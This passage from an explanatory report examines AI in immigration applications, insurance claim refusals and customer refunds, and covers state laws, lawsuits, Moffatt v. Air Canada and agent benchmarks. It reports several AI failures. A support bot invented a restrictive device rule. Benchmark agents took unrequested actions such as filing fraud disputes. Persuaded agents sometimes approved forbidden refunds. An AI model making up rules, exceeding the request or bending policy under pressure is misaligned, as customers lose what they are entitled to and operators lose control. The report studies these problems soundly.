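Answering "yes" could also be wrong. If he applied for more time before his permission ran out, the law may have extended that permission while the Home Office considered the application, so he might be reporting an overstay that never happened. He knows when he flew home, but he may need an adviser to tell him when his permission ended.

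*Open Casebook* gives law students an American version of this problem. A man applying for a tourist visa denies ever having been in the United States, although he visited 25 years earlier and overstayed by three weeks. On the facts given, the truth would probably not have barred him, because the State Department's bars for unlawful presence start at 180 days and last three or ten years after departure. He can therefore argue that his lie was immaterial. But the officer may decide that it cut off questions about his record, in which case the lie could make him permanently ineligible.

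An AI can help the man returning to the UK by drafting a request for his Home Office records, building a timeline from his tickets and passport stamps, and writing a short explanation of the overstay. It should mark any missing date as missing, because a plausible guess becomes his statement once he signs.

If the records clearly show an overstay, the applicant doesn't need a professional to tell him to answer truthfully, but he should see the question, the proposed answer and the consequences of a false one, and then choose for himself. A single "approve and submit" button at the end of a long form doesn't give him that choice. OpenAI's rule that a human must review such submissions would probably allow the button, so the app's designer should make him confirm each answer about his immigration history separately. The IAA lets carers and social workers without registration explain a form's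 questions and enter the applicant's responses, and an AI could work the same way.

An applicant with a past overstay should speak to an adviser before submitting if the records are unclear or he has also had a refusal or a removal. If he can't afford an adviser, an AI that recommends disclosing a known overstay is much safer than one that recommends leaving it out, just as it is safer for an AI to send a patient to hospital than to tell him to stay at home. Disclosure is riskier for someone who is still in the country unlawfully, because it could lead to her removal, so she needs an adviser before she tells the government anything.

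### Evidence from immigration cases

There is little published evidence on how accurately chatbots answer immigration questions or on applicants they have harmed. Most of the documented errors come from lawyers and advisers. The UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, saw "a considerable increase" in invented legal authorities in the second half of 2025, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The tribunal's forms now require legal representatives to confirm that each case they cite exists, can be found using the citation and supports their argument.

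Raphael Folarin cited non-existent cases from ChatGPT when he challenged the IAA's refusal to register him as an adviser. Legal Futures' *Tribunal* reported that a lower tribunal feared he might take "a similar approach" when advising others. The tribunal did not find that any client had lost a visa.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) told New Canadian Media that applicants and representatives increasingly use generative AI for letters, forms and supporting narratives, and that it has found fraudulent applications made with AI. It gave no numbers for either. Even good records of refusals would miss much of the harm from bad advice, because an officer who finds a false answer usually can't tell whether a chatbot suggested it. Those records would also leave out people who never applied because an AI wrongly discouraged them.

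### AI in government decisions

Governments also use AI when they assess applications. The UK Home Office has tested two tools for asylum caseworkers, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that searches policy documents. In an evaluation published in April 2025, it reported that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the search tool 37 minutes. These add up to the hour per case that the Home Office said AI could save, a figure also given in Legal Futures' *New powers for regulator to crack down on immigration advisers*.

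The Home Office found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and removed them from the trial. The 9% includes both false accounts of what someone said and missing references, which are less serious. At that rate, a thousand cases would produce about 90 faulty summaries. A caseworker who reads the full transcript to check for errors loses much of the 23 minutes saved, and one who reads only the summary may never notice that it left out a threat or an arrest. The asylum seeker or her lawyer could spot the omission more easily, but only if the Home Office shows them the summary.

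Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses AI to sort applications, write summaries for officers and run chatbots. It says these tools don't make decisions and that final decisions, "particularly refusals", remain with trained officers after a full human review. IRCC is right to require a person for refusals, but sorting can also harm an applicant. If the AI puts a student's application in a slower queue, she may miss the start of term before any officer has read it. An officer who knows the AI marked a case as complicated may also look harder for reasons to refuse it.

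American law gives consular officers the sole authority to approve or refuse visas abroad. The U.S. State Department's manual forbids them to delegate decisions on temporary visas to clerical staff. The department wrote that rule with people in mind, but it would be odd if officers could delegate those decisions to software instead.

The European Union's AI Act classes several migration tools as high-risk, although the duties attached to that label don't apply to them yet. These tools include AI that public authorities use to assess the risks a traveller poses, or to help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including whether the evidence is reliable. An AI advisor that helps an applicant fill in her own form isn't included.

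The Act also has an exception for AI that only prepares material for a human assessment, as long as it doesn't profile people or materially influence the outcome. An asylum agency could argue that a summary is only preparation. That would be hard to defend if caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript, because they couldn't consider anything it left out.

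## Insurance claims: paying a claim and refusing one

An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy. The policyholder or the hospital that treated her files it. The insurer checks whether the policy was in force, whether it covers the loss or treatment and whether the amount is right, then decides whether to pay in full, pay part or refuse. A policyholder who disagrees can appeal, usually to the insurer first and then to an outside reviewer.

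Insurers decide whether to cover some treatments before the patient receives them, a process called prior authorisation. If the insurer refuses, as it did for the woman who needs a scan, the patient may never get the treatment, whereas a claim refused after treatment may leave her owing thousands for care she has already had.

Insurers approve most of these requests. Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people) ruled on nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million, or about 6%. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the refusals, but more than 80% of those appeals succeeded (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

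### Who may refuse treatment

Several American states now let software approve a request but allow only a qualified person to refuse it on medical grounds. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" for reasons based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

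California treats software much as it treats an insurer's ordinary staff, who may approve a request but may not refuse one without a suitable licence. Read alone, the sentence on who determines medical necessity would stop software from approving anything, because an approval is also a determination. But that sentence refers to the part of the statute that sets the rule for staff, which restricts only refusals and modifications.

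*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) compares the laws that four more states passed in 2025. The details below come from the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, Maryland's code as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) and the final version of the Texas Legislature's act. The last column applies each law to a case where an AI recommends refusing the scan and a doctor signs the refusal.

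| State | The limit | Is the signed refusal lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | A medical director must review each refusal individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Only if the director used independent medical judgment |
| Maryland | AI "may not deny, delay, or modify health care services" | Probably, if the doctor really made the decision |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds | Yes, if the doctor had some other basis for it |
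| Texas | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Unclear |

Texas law is unclear on whether software may recommend refusing a claim, because the legislature changed the bill's wording. An earlier draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* forbade using software to "suggest" or "recommend" a refusal, or to assist in making one. The final act dropped those words, which suggests legislators wanted to let software make recommendations. But a doctor who adopts a recommendation without much thought has arguably let the software make part of the decision.

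Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington also passed laws in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Iowa's law, in force since 1 July, expressly lets AI do the initial review of a request but not be the sole basis for refusing it. Georgia's law will let AI take part in decisions from January 2027, but AI may not issue a refusal until after a human review involving a clinician. Washington requires insurers to report each year what percentage of their prior authorisation refusals involved AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

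RISE Health finds that all seven laws share the principle that an algorithm doesn't make the final decision on a refusal. Alabama's law may be an exception. RISE Health says it requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, consider each patient's records and certify their safeguards every year, but doesn't mention any requirement for a human decision.

Most of these laws cover only refusals on medical grounds. An insurer might still let software reject a claim because the policy excludes the treatment or the hospital used the wrong billing code. Texas expressly allows automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection. In Illinois, from 2028, a person will have to review every case of downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed.

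State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which follows federal rules. Those rules let plans use AI to assist with prior authorisation if it takes account of the patient's own condition, according to Holland & Knight (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* reported that President Trump also signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to override most state regulation of AI, but states have kept passing these laws.

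### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation, but in January 2026 it began requiring it for certain services in six states under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Private technology companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI.

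WISeR has the same rule on refusals as many states. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a suitably licensed clinician must review every refusal to confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage criteria. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.

The way CMS pays the companies works against this safeguard. A company can earn money for refusing a request that doesn't meet the criteria but gets no such payment for an approval. CMS bases the payment on what Medicare usually spends on the service in that region, then adjusts it for quality. Nebraska forbids private reviewers to take pay based on how many requests they refuse, so this arrangement would probably be illegal there if a private insurer used it.

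CMS tries to correct the incentive. A company gets no payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns its refusal, and only one payment per patient for a given service, so it can't profit from refusing the same request repeatedly. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments for inaccurate or late ones. The audits are especially important because the company would otherwise still be paid for a wrong refusal that nobody challenges.

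### Why approvals and refusals differ

The usual argument is that a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while a wrong payment costs the insurer money. Paying for thousands of unnecessary scans does less harm to an insurer than a missed tumour does to a patient. The insurer can also check a sample of its payments later and correct the software, but a patient may not recover from months without treatment.

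Supporters of California's law also argued, in a statement on the California State Senate website, that an algorithm doesn't "fully know and understand a patient's medical history". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why refusing a claim should be treated differently from paying one, because software that misunderstands a patient's history could also approve the wrong treatment.

A better explanation is that a doctor has already asked for the treatment. Software that approves the request goes along with a licensed professional who knows the patient, but a refusal overrules that professional, so another professional should have to agree to it. This also explains why the rule wouldn't justify letting an AI prescribe the treatment.

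The insurer doesn't always bear the cost of a wrong payment. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer to process them. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers are suing UnitedHealth over payments they say it wrongly approved from such plans (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). An insurer paying claims with an employer's money has less reason to refuse valid ones, but also less reason to catch fraudulent bills.

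Approving an unnecessary operation can also harm the patient, and approvals can be hard to reverse. In Nebraska, an insurer generally can't withdraw an approval if the patient receives the care within 60 days, and it must pay unless an exception such as deliberate deception applies. Insurers should therefore audit automatic approvals and have a person review unusually risky or expensive requests. But these problems don't justify making patients wait for a person to approve routine scans.

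The rule also seems practical to staff. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of the 3.2 million refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2023, the work would take about 530,000 hours, or roughly 300 full-time reviewers nationwide. The true number would be higher because clinicians must also read requests they end up approving, but it would still be modest for a programme that handles nearly 50 million requests a year.

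### Delay can do as much harm as refusal

A patient who waits two months for an approval goes without treatment for those two months, even if the insurer never refuses the claim. A rule that sends every likely refusal to a clinician can lengthen the wait if the insurer hires too few clinicians.

WISeR's first months brought long delays. In February 2026, CMS told Genzeon, the company reviewing requests in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, although Genzeon was supposed to issue initial decisions within three days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) also describes a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. They reported that procedures they once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approval.

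The companies blamed much of the trouble on a rushed start, and Genzeon said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain records of the pilot. It concluded that WISeR had caused "widespread delays and denials of care" and that the records included reports of patient harm (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). But Hanson notes that CMS's warning letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

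Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared care in the six WISeR states with trends elsewhere over the first six months of 2026. Patients in those states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services WISeR targets, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months.

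Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers couldn't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Her co-author Michael Barnett suggested that doctors may be adapting to the new system. If some have stopped requesting certain treatments, there are no refusals to review in those cases, so a rule that a clinician must review every refusal can't protect their patients.

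To limit delay, California requires an insurer to decide a normal request within five business days of receiving the information it needs, and within 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to her health. The state can fine an insurer that misses these deadlines. Nebraska has a stronger remedy. A request there counts as approved if the insurer misses the deadline, so the insurer can't save money by employing too few reviewers.

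California and Maryland also forbid AI to "delay" care, but it isn't clear what counts as a delay. Suppose software approves 80 requests at once and leaves 20 for a doctor to read the next day. Those 20 patients wait longer than the others, but perhaps no longer than they would have without AI. It would make more sense to apply the ban when software makes patients wait longer than the ordinary process would, for instance by repeatedly asking for records the insurer already has.

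WISeR's future is uncertain. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would have cut off its funding, but the bill stalled.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second signature

A doctor's signature on a refusal doesn't prove that the doctor considered the case. In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches.

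Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes and didn't use AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Refused claims do differ from refused prior authorisations in this way, but the patient may still have to pay the bill, and a patient who gets an unexpected bill for one test may avoid the next test.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. A judge narrowed the case in 2025 but let part of it proceed. Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026, according to Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.

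The newer state laws would make such a system harder to defend, whether or not it counts as AI. California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", and no doctor can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Arizona's requirement to review each refusal individually seems to rule out signing them in batches. Nebraska's "sole basis" wording is weaker, because an insurer could argue that the doctor's brief glance was a second basis. However, the state separately requires a physician or other qualified clinician to make the decision.

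None of these three laws sets a minimum time for a review. A fixed minimum would be crude, since some refusals are simple and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. A regulator could learn more by comparing the number of refusals each doctor signs with the hours that doctor worked. California also requires the insurer to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of whoever was responsible for the refusal, and a reviewer who expects a call about a case has a reason to read it first.

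### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The families of two Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in Minnesota in November 2023. The two sides dispute whether clinicians made the coverage decisions at all. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle the year before. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

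The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient needs. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the program to refuse care in breach of its insurance agreements. UnitedHealth has said that the tool only helps staff and families plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

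Potter reports that naviHealth, according to its internal documents, aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, a clinician could have signed every refusal and still had little freedom to disagree with the program.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over nH Predict allege that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, fewer than two refusals in every thousand would have been both appealed and overturned. Many reports call the 90% figure the program's "error rate", but the patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the figure can't show how often the program was wrong overall. It does suggest that many patients who accepted a refusal could have won.

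The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict replaced the clinicians. Its decisions so far concern which claims may proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over:

- In February 2025, the judge let some of the claims proceed but not all, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.
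- In September 2025, the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients' cases, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reported.
- On 9 March 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

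In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for the families to ask to represent other patients. The families want damages for the extra amount that customers allegedly paid for insurance that didn't deliver what it promised. By August, UnitedHealth was seeking to add a defence based on a doctrine that restricts lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators. The families argue in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth should have raised this defence sooner.

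The surviving claims depend on a promise in the plan documents, so a victory for the families wouldn't establish a general right to a human decision. Another insurer could try to avoid the same claim by promising less, but it couldn't avoid a law like California's that way.

### AI that drafts the patient's appeal

Patients can use AI too, as the woman with the refused scan did to draft her appeal, and the low rate of appeals suggests that many others need help. State laws in California and Texas require insurers to explain their clinical reasons for a refusal and describe the criteria they used, so an AI drafting an appeal can search the patient's records for evidence that she meets each criterion.

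She should check the facts herself, such as whether she finished the six weeks of physiotherapy that the insurer requires. Her doctor should check the medical argument and any research it cites, because an AI can invent a medical study as easily as a court case. A doctor is a better reviewer than a lawyer for most of these appeals, since the dispute is about her treatment, not the law. If the doctor has no time to read the letter, the patient can ask for a short note confirming the main medical facts, then remove any study she can't find.

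Claimable, an American start-up that charges patients for AI-drafted appeals, has reported a success rate of around 80%. This is weak evidence that the service helps, because more than 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2023. The two groups of patients differ, however, so the comparison doesn't show that the service fails to help. A fair test would take patients with similar refusals, offer the tool to some of them, and compare how many in each group got their treatment.

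Such a test should count the patients who never appeal, because the tool may help them most. Suppose insurers refuse 1,000 requests, patients appeal 120 of the refusals, and 80% of those appeals succeed, so 96 patients get treatment. If an AI tool made appealing easy enough that patients filed 400 appeals, 200 patients would get treatment even if the success rate fell to 50%. The seller's success rate would look worse even though more patients got treatment.

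Insurers may respond to large numbers of AI-drafted appeals by using their own AI to answer them. Nebraska's law limits this by requiring a physician to review every appeal of a refused prior authorisation. The physician must have relevant expertise, no direct involvement in the original refusal and no financial interest in the result, which makes the review much more independent than a second run of the same software.

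### Home and renters insurance

Insurers outside healthcare can follow a similar rule without a law on medical necessity. Lemonade, an American company that insures homes and renters' belongings, uses a claims bot called AI Jim, which pays simple claims on its own and passes others to staff. In 2016, the bot paid a customer for a stolen coat in three seconds. After critics questioned its use of AI in 2021, Lemonade said it had never let AI decline a claim automatically.

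The reasons for having a person refuse claims are weaker here, because a later payment makes up for most of the harm of wrongly refusing a claim for a coat. The person handling a claim for a gift with no receipt needs the authority to pay it but doesn't need a medical licence. Delay is more serious for a family whose home has burned down, because it could leave them with nowhere to live.

Automatic payments can also hide a partial refusal. If a customer claims $900 for a stolen bicycle and the insurer's software offers her $300, the insurer has refused two-thirds of the claim. She may accept because the money is available at once, without realising that she could dispute the amount. Before she accepts, the insurer should tell her how it valued the bicycle and let her ask a member of staff to reconsider the offer.

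## Refunds: small sums and promises that bind the company

If an AI should make any kind of decision alone, a simple refund is the best candidate. Refunds are usually small, and the shop has often written down its rules, such as how many days a customer has to return a pair of shoes. A shop can correct most wrong refusals by paying later. Wrong payments are harder to reverse, since few shops will chase anyone for $30, but a shop can treat some of them as a cost of doing business.

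An AI that handles refunds also tells customers what they are entitled to, and some of them spend money because of the answer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) quotes the chatbot's reply from Moffatt's screenshot, which said that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date.

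That was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the same website saying that the airline did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. The evidence does not show whether they discussed claiming the reduced fare after the trip.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, applied for the refund within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Christopher Rivers decided it.

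Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another and couldn't know which part was accurate. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

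On 14 February 2024, Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had carelessly given a customer wrong information, and the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been C$20 higher. Rivers made two C$10 errors in the arithmetic, which software would have done better. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 that Rivers used, and the other error is in the calculation of what the outward flight should have cost.

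The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley says the ruling analysed the problem "rather superficially" but would probably be the first of many such cases. Regulators have since taken the same position on who is responsible. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

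### Promises that nobody approved

Moffatt won because they had bought tickets after reading the chatbot's answer; Rivers did not rule that the chatbot had made a contract. A customer who first read the same answer after flying home might therefore have received nothing. The answer became final when Moffatt paid for the first ticket, and no one at Air Canada had approved it. The employees who later handled the refund request could have honoured the promise, but by then Moffatt had already relied on it.

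A cap on what the AI may pay would not have prevented this, because the chatbot only gave information. A company that lets its AI refund up to $50 also has to control what the AI tells people about larger refunds. It could have the AI quote the written policy and escalate any question the policy doesn't answer. A link to the policy is not enough if the AI's summary contradicts it.

An AI can also invent a rule that is too strict. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, a bot called Sam replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported. Cursor had no such rule. The user didn't know that Sam was a bot and shared the reply on Reddit, where several people said they were cancelling.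 An employee corrected the mistake three hours later, and Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised, according to dev.ua.

Cursor found out quickly because its users compared notes in public. If a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that she can't return a sale item, she will probably keep it. She believes the rule is real, so she has no reason to complain, and the company has no complaint to investigate. Mistakes like Air Canada's are more likely to come to light, because the customer eventually asks for the money.

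### How large a refund should an AI pay alone?

A company can let its AI pay refunds up to a set limit and pass larger ones to staff. Staff should also handle some small refunds, for instance if the customer disputes the company's record of what happened, if the request looks fraudulent, or if the customer is ill or distressed and can't easily argue her case.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of AI customer service, uses written service guidelines that divide the work in a similar way. It contains 132 cases:

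- In 71, the AI has to approve or refuse the request by rule. In 68 of these, the policy also lets it offer to pass a refused case to a manager.
- In 34, it has to escalate.
- In 12, the customer misremembers a fact that the company's records contradict.
- In 10, the AI has to verify the customer's identity before acting.
- In 5, the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing.

The researchers selected these cases, so the numbers don't show how often real customers need a person. The last group shows a flaw that automation can make worse. A company that pays only the people who push penalises customers who believe its first answer.

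Simple arithmetic can suggest where to set the limit. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a human review costs $4 and 5% of the AI's refunds are wrong. A $30 refund then puts an average of $1.50 at risk, so checking it costs more than it could save. A $300 refund puts $15 at risk and is worth checking. The two costs are equal at $80, but only if the reviewer catches every error. In general, review saves the company money if

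r × e × c > k

where r is the size of the refund, e is the share of refunds that are wrong, c is the share of wrong refunds that the reviewer catches, and k is the cost of a review. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from $80 to about $133.

The company also needs a limit on how much the AI may pay each customer over, say, a month. Otherwise someone could split a $300 claim into ten claims of $30, and people who find wording that persuades the AI could keep using it.

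The formula counts money that the company pays out by mistake, but not money that it keeps when the AI wrongly refuses a refund. For example, the AI might refuse 100 of 1,000 requests for $30 each, including 20 that it should have approved. If three of those 20 customers complain and get their money, the other 17 lose $510 between them, which the company keeps. Having a careful person check all 100 refusals would cost the company $400 and return the $510 to the customers, leaving the company $910 worse off than if it had done nothing.

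A company that considers only its own costs will therefore never choose to check small refusals. As with insurance claims, refusals need a stricter rule than payments do. Reviewing every refused $30 refund may still be excessive. If the AI instead gives its reason and offers a quick review by someone who can approve the refund, the company spends $4 on a review only when a customer asks for one. This works only if customers can easily see the offer and know enough to doubt the refusal.

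The CMA relies on review after the fact. In its example of an AI agent that processes refunds, someone with appropriate experience regularly reads the agent's conversations with customers and checks that its decisions reflect what each customer asked for, including any differences in time limits or amounts. The company also has to make sure that the AI follows the company's terms and respects customers' legal rights, such as those over faulty goods. In the CMA's example of a problem, the AI sometimes fails to apply a shop's extended returns period. This leads to wrongful refusals, which a company would miss if it audited only the refunds it paid.

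### How reliably AI agents follow refund policies

The most widely used tests of customer-service agents come from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. In *τ-bench* (2024) and its successors, one AI plays a customer and another has to help, using a written policy and tools that can change orders or bookings. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the policy, and others require it to carry out a permitted one correctly. A single success rate combines the two, so it doesn't show how many failures were wrongful refusals.

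*τ-bench* also introduced a stricter score called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds in three attempts out of four, its pass^1 is 75%. Its pass^2 is 50%, because both attempts succeed in three of the six possible pairs, and its pass^4 is zero.

Refund decisions need to be consistent because customers can ask again. If an agent approves a forbidden refund in 5% of conversations, and each conversation is independent, a customer who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it. Honest customers who accept the first answer don't get this advantage.

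*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026) adapted the tests for Japan and ran them on 18 models, three times per task. Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks and 84.5% of the retail ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.7% and 83.0%, and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, completed 89.3% and 81.6%. No model exceeded 85.1% in retail. These figures are averages over the three attempts, so the share of tasks that a model completed all three times can't be higher and is probably lower.

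The researchers also found mistakes in the original tests. About 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the agent had to guess which one matched the answer key. The original scoring also left out attempts in which the agent repeatedly sent an empty reply or a malformed command. Correcting this flaw lowered the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the English airline tasks from 93.3% to 28.7%. Companies choosing an agent should be wary of high scores from before these corrections.

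Some failures happen because the written policy allows more than one answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade their cabin, and upgraded tickets can be changed. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. Three models each tried two tasks involving this gap, with four attempts per task. They gave the expected answer in one of 12 attempts at the first task and six of 12 at the second. The benchmark's maintainers later revised the tasks, allowing the workaround in one and ruling it out in the other.

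Whether a customer in that position gets her flight changed could depend on chance and on which model the airline uses. The models in this test (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) are older than most of those in *J-tau*, but a better model can't find an answer that the policy doesn't contain. The airline has to decide the rule, and until it does, the agent should escalate such cases.

In retail, neither gap caused a failure because the ordering software enforced the rules itself. For instance, once an agent had modified an order, the software blocked further changes. Cao suggests that simple rules are easier to build into software than complex ones, but cautions that two sets of tasks can't prove it. Even so, a shop should probably program its $50 limit into the payment system rather than just tell the AI to follow it, so that neither a mistake nor a persuasive customer can get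 the AI to pay more.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the rules first. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, they must search 698 documents to handle requests to an invented bank, including disputed transactions. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% in all four attempts. Some models took the right action and then an unrequested one, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Qwen3.8 Max has since scored 51.3%, the highest result on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

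Agents also find it harder to talk on the phone than to type. Sierra's *τ-voice* reported that the best voice agent completed 67% of the older customer-service tasks in April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025. Agents using text completed about 85%.

Most of these tasks are probably harder than refunding a lost parcel, so an 85% score doesn't mean a shop's AI would get 15% of its refunds wrong. The results support automating simple returns, where the software can check the order's status and the amount, but not letting an AI settle disputed bank charges alone.

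### The right to reach a person

Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that forbids companies to rely only on answering machines or similar systems. A customer who asks for a person on the phone must get one, and the wait must be no more than three minutes in at least 95% of cases on average, according to Clifford Chance's *Ley servicio de atencion a la clientela* (2026). The law covers large companies and providers of basic services, unless their sector has its own rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025).

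Companies also have to resolve complaints within 15 working days, or five if the complaint is about a wrongful charge, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*. This deadline may help someone seeking a refund more than a quick conversation would, because the company has to decide by then.

*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, July 2026) reported that new EU rules would soon let shoppers ask for human help. A right to help with shopping may not cover a refund dispute months later. A 2023 EU directive contains a similar right for financial services sold at a distance, but it guarantees access to a person only before the customer signs the contract. Afterwards, the right applies only "in justified cases".

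California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request or schedule an appointment, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). They also may not present a chatbot as human. That rule would have applied to "Sam" if Cursor's maker had been large enough. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

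An earlier draft allowed only five minutes. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid, and a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) complained that the bill covered even free services. Legislators extended the time and excluded free services. They also dropped a requirement that companies set up a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach a person. That process would have helped show whether the law was working.

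According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, endless loops of automated replies can be especially harmful to people with disputed transactions. But the law defines a customer service agent only as a natural person who provides service or support, so the agent may have no authority over refunds. Moffatt reached Air Canada's staff by phone and email and still needed a tribunal to get the money.

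## How a draft is passed to a human reviewer

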